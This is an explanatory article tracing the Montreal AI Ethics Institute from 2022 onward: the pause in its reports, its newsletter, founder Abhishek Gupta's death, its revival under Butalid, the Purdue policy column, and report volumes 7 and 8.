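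## What changed after early 2022, and what followed Gupta's death?

MAIEI published no State of AI Ethics report between February 2022 and November 2025. The newsletter continued until the summer of 2024, about three months before Gupta died. Butalid then took over the institute, restarted the newsletter and revived the report, which is now a yearly collection of essays, mostly by people outside the institute.

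### The gap in the reports

The first six volumes appeared within 20 months. Then the series stopped, and the institute does not seem to have explained why. When it announced volume 7 in *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (2025), it mentioned only "a pause since February 2022".

That issue does explain why the report came back. The institute had held hundreds of conversations and reviewed more than 800 pieces published on its website since 2018. It concluded that people in different fields were learning useful lessons about AI, some from projects that had failed quietly, but rarely sharing them. It also wanted the report to be a tribute to Gupta and promised a new volume every year.

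Butalid seems to have stepped back from the institute sometime before 2024. In his foreword to volume 7, he wrote that he had been building a startup in digital assets and risk management, and that Gupta's death brought him back to lead the organisation. He did not say when he stepped back or connect it with the missing reports. He had not left completely, though. A photograph published by the institute shows him representing it in Toronto on 17 June 2024, at a reception it hosted with IBM, Meta and ServiceNow. The institute had joined the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI.

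### What continued until 2024

The newsletter is the clearest sign of activity during the gap. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sitemap* for 2024 lists 16 issues, numbered 139 to 154. The first 14 came out by late June, roughly one a fortnight, although the institute still called the newsletter weekly. It had probably slowed some time before, since a weekly newsletter that began in early 2020 would have reached about issue 200 by the start of 2024.

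The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics Brief #152* (2024) summarizes three research papers and three news articles. The institute was therefore still producing the kind of material that had filled the reports, though it had stopped collecting it into volumes.

Much of the rest of the issue was advice for people running responsible AI programmes inside organisations. One item covered staff who follow the letter of a policy but not its spirit, and another covered "zombie policies", rules that remain in place long after they have stopped working. The issue does not name the writers, but Gupta probably wrote some of it, because this was his day job. His profile at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, where he was a fellow, says he advised BCG's clients on building such programmes.

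He had several other public roles by then. According to the same profile, he led work at the Green Software Foundation on a way of measuring software's carbon emissions, which became an international standard. His essay on sustainable AI had won a prize in 2021 from The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. His writing from 2023 and 2024 is harder to trace. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's press page lists an IEEE Spectrum article from July 2024, *AI Missteps Could Unravel Global Peace and Security*. The subject fits his fellowship, but the page includes both articles by the institute's people and coverage of them, so the listing alone does not show that he wrote it.

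There is less evidence about the institute's other early activities, and it is unclear whether its consultation responses, learning community or meetups were still going in 2024. The last consultation response with a known date went to the US commission in January 2021. The website still linked to the learning community in November 2026, but the link may have outlasted the activity. The meetups may have continued informally or stopped during the pandemic.

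The newsletter itself paused for nearly six months after issue 152, starting about three months before Gupta died. The institute gave no reason for this pause either. Issue 152 is undated, but it mentions the reception in Toronto and a G7 summit held a few days earlier, so it probably came out in the second half of June. The institute does not seem to have planned a break, because it promised to print the best reader reply "next week". The only item in the archive between issues 152 and 153 is the notice of Gupta's death.

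### The decision to carry on

Gupta died on 30 September 2024, aged 31, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute announced his death the next day.

The organisers of the Montreal Startup Community Awards paid tribute to Gupta on 28 November, according to BetaKit's *Montréal tech marks year’s successes and struggles at sixth Startup Community Awards*. His parents and brother attended. In his speech, Butalid asked anyone interested in building the institute with him and his team to get in touch, so he had evidently decided by then to keep it open.

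He explained the decision eleven days later in his open letter, which the institute published. He wrote that "in moments of grief" closing had felt like "the most straightforward option". He mentioned no debts or other practical problems that would have forced the institute to close. After talking to friends, colleagues, advisers and a "small but dedicated team", he concluded that the work and the community they had built over seven years were too important to give up.

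The letter was also an appeal for paid subscriptions, donations and corporate sponsorship, so Butalid had good reason to sound confident, but his plans were specific. He wanted to publish the newsletter every two weeks from 10 December and increase its subscribers to 100,000. He also wanted paid staff, researchers and funded projects. He hoped to set up a memorial scholarship or a series of seminars at McGill, where Gupta had studied.

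### What became of the plans

Butalid kept his promise about the newsletter. On its home page, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dates issue 202 to 27 October 2026, exactly 49 fortnights after issue 153 was due on 10 December 2024, so it does not seem to have missed an issue. The dates it gives for three issues in spring 2025 fit the same schedule, as do those of the five issues from early 2026 in the archive of *The AI Ethics Brief*.

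The readership has grown much more slowly than he hoped. These are the institute's own rounded figures:

| Date | Subscribers or readers |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | More than 15,000 |
| About September 2025 | More than 17,500 |
| November 2025 | More than 20,000 |
| June 2026 | More than 21,000 |

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #193* gives the last figure as a number of "readers", presumably meaning subscribers. An increase of 6,000 in 18 months is respectable for a specialist newsletter, but at that rate it would take about 20 more years to reach 100,000. Butalid set no deadline for that target and may have meant it more as an ambition than a forecast.

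It is less clear what happened to the plan for paid staff and funded projects. In about September 2025, the institute said it was still moving towards financial sustainability, and it invited companies and foundations to sponsor volume 7. In June 2026, it was still asking readers for subscriptions and donations. An organisation with salaried staff might do the same, so these appeals do not show whether the institute pays anyone.

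The outcome of the scholarship or seminar series is also unknown. Butalid had expected to hold a memorial for Gupta in January 2025, and the institute later announced a gathering in Montreal for 10 April. In February 2025 the institute and two other local organisations, Comz Global and Open North, took part in a public event at McGill on practical ways to make AI ethical. The announcement, McGill University's *How MTL Does AI Right* (2025), does not describe the event as part of a memorial series.

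The open letter did not mention reviving the public consultations, and Butalid has since criticised how governments run theirs. In the foreword to volume 7, he complained about 30-day "consultation sprints" that ask civil society groups to volunteer their expertise while companies send paid policy teams. At a forum in Victoria in August 2025, the institute argued for "co-creation", or involving the public at every stage of designing an AI system. This was a change for the institute, whose early policy work consisted largely of answering consultations.

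The institute has tried at least once to put the idea into practice. It helped to shape a series of workshops in which members of the public would discuss and design their own visions of technology. The first was scheduled for 25 June 2026 in Montreal, at a large academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The others were planned for London and online.

### The partnership with Purdue

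On 18 March 2025 the newsletter introduced AI Policy Corner, a column about AI laws and policies. The institute produces it with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University. Purdue's *The Montreal AI Ethics Institute* lists the institute as a partner of the lab.

Students write the column. They work on AGORA, a database of AI laws, standards and other policy documents that the lab runs with Georgetown University. The students label each document using a fixed set of categories, and two researchers check every entry. The group discusses its findings each week, and then usually one student writes a short article and a second person reviews it. The column had published more than 15 articles by November 2025, on subjects from deepfakes in Colorado to AI policy in Kenya, and it was still running in late October 2026.

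One of the lab's directors wrote in volume 7 that the partnership was partly personal. He had led responsible AI work at JPMorgan Chase while Gupta did similar work at BCG, and the two had helped each other with the problems of being an ethicist inside a large company. He wanted the column to help continue Gupta's work.

The arrangement gives the institute a regular supply of articles based on careful reading of the documents, and gives the students an audience of thousands. University students in Montreal write another column, Recess, through the Canadian branch of the youth organisation Encode. These columns let the institute publish more than its own small team could write.

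### Volumes 7 and 8

Volume 7 appeared on 4 November 2025, the date the institute had promised. In its press release, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025) reported 17 chapters, 48 essays and 58 contributors. Butalid edited it with Connor Wright, the institute's director of partnerships, and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia.

This volume consisted of short essays written for the report, often by people describing their own field, rather than summaries. Butalid argued in the foreword that decisions about AI are decisions about power, and that people need to understand AI well enough to challenge those decisions. He described the volume as "a state of AI ethics, from where we sit" and acknowledged that many regions were missing.

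The institute invited contributions to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* on 25 May 2026 and published the report on 10 November. It covers subjects such as surveillance, military AI, work, data centres and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Butalid and Wright (2026) are its only editors. The rest of the production team was Kei Baritugo (copy editing and marketing), Keilah Abello (operations) and Mo Akif (digital production).

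Only three of the 91 listed contributors give the institute as their affiliation. The others include Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, two members of a film workers' union and an employee of a London borough council. Many are academics, but the list has more people from unions, local government and community groups than the institute's early reports did.

The newsletter probably helped find some of the contributors. In June 2026 it recommended sessions at the Montreal conference and invited the speakers to write for volume 8. At least three people whose sessions or papers it had mentioned, Anne Pasek, Jess Reia and Chiara Ullstein, contributed, though they may have done so through other connections with the editors.

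As in volume 7, the acknowledgements thank paid subscribers. They do not name any corporate sponsors, unlike the January 2021 report.

Volume 8 has received modest outside attention so far. AIhub, a website that publishes free information about AI, covered it in *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), which describes the themes and lists the chapters without assessing them. The article calls the report "published yearly", which has been true only since 2025.

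### The institute without Gupta

Gupta had been the institute's principal researcher and main public voice. Butalid wrote in the open letter that he did not intend to fill Gupta's shoes, and he has taken over only part of the role. He edits the newsletter and the report, speaks at conferences and comments on AI policy in the press. No one on the volume 8 team has the title of principal researcher, and its members are listed as working in editing, marketing, operations and production.

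MAIEI now works more like a small publisher than a research group. The change began under Gupta, as the reports came to rely more on outside contributors. Some of the people are the same. Marianna Ganapini and Akif were both on the core team in 2021, and Ganapini wrote an introductory essay for volume 7.

This way of working depends less on one person, which matters to an organisation that nearly closed after losing its founder. It also makes the institute's own opinions harder to identify than they were in its policy responses. Volume 8 carries a disclaimer that contributors' views are their own and not necessarily the institute's.
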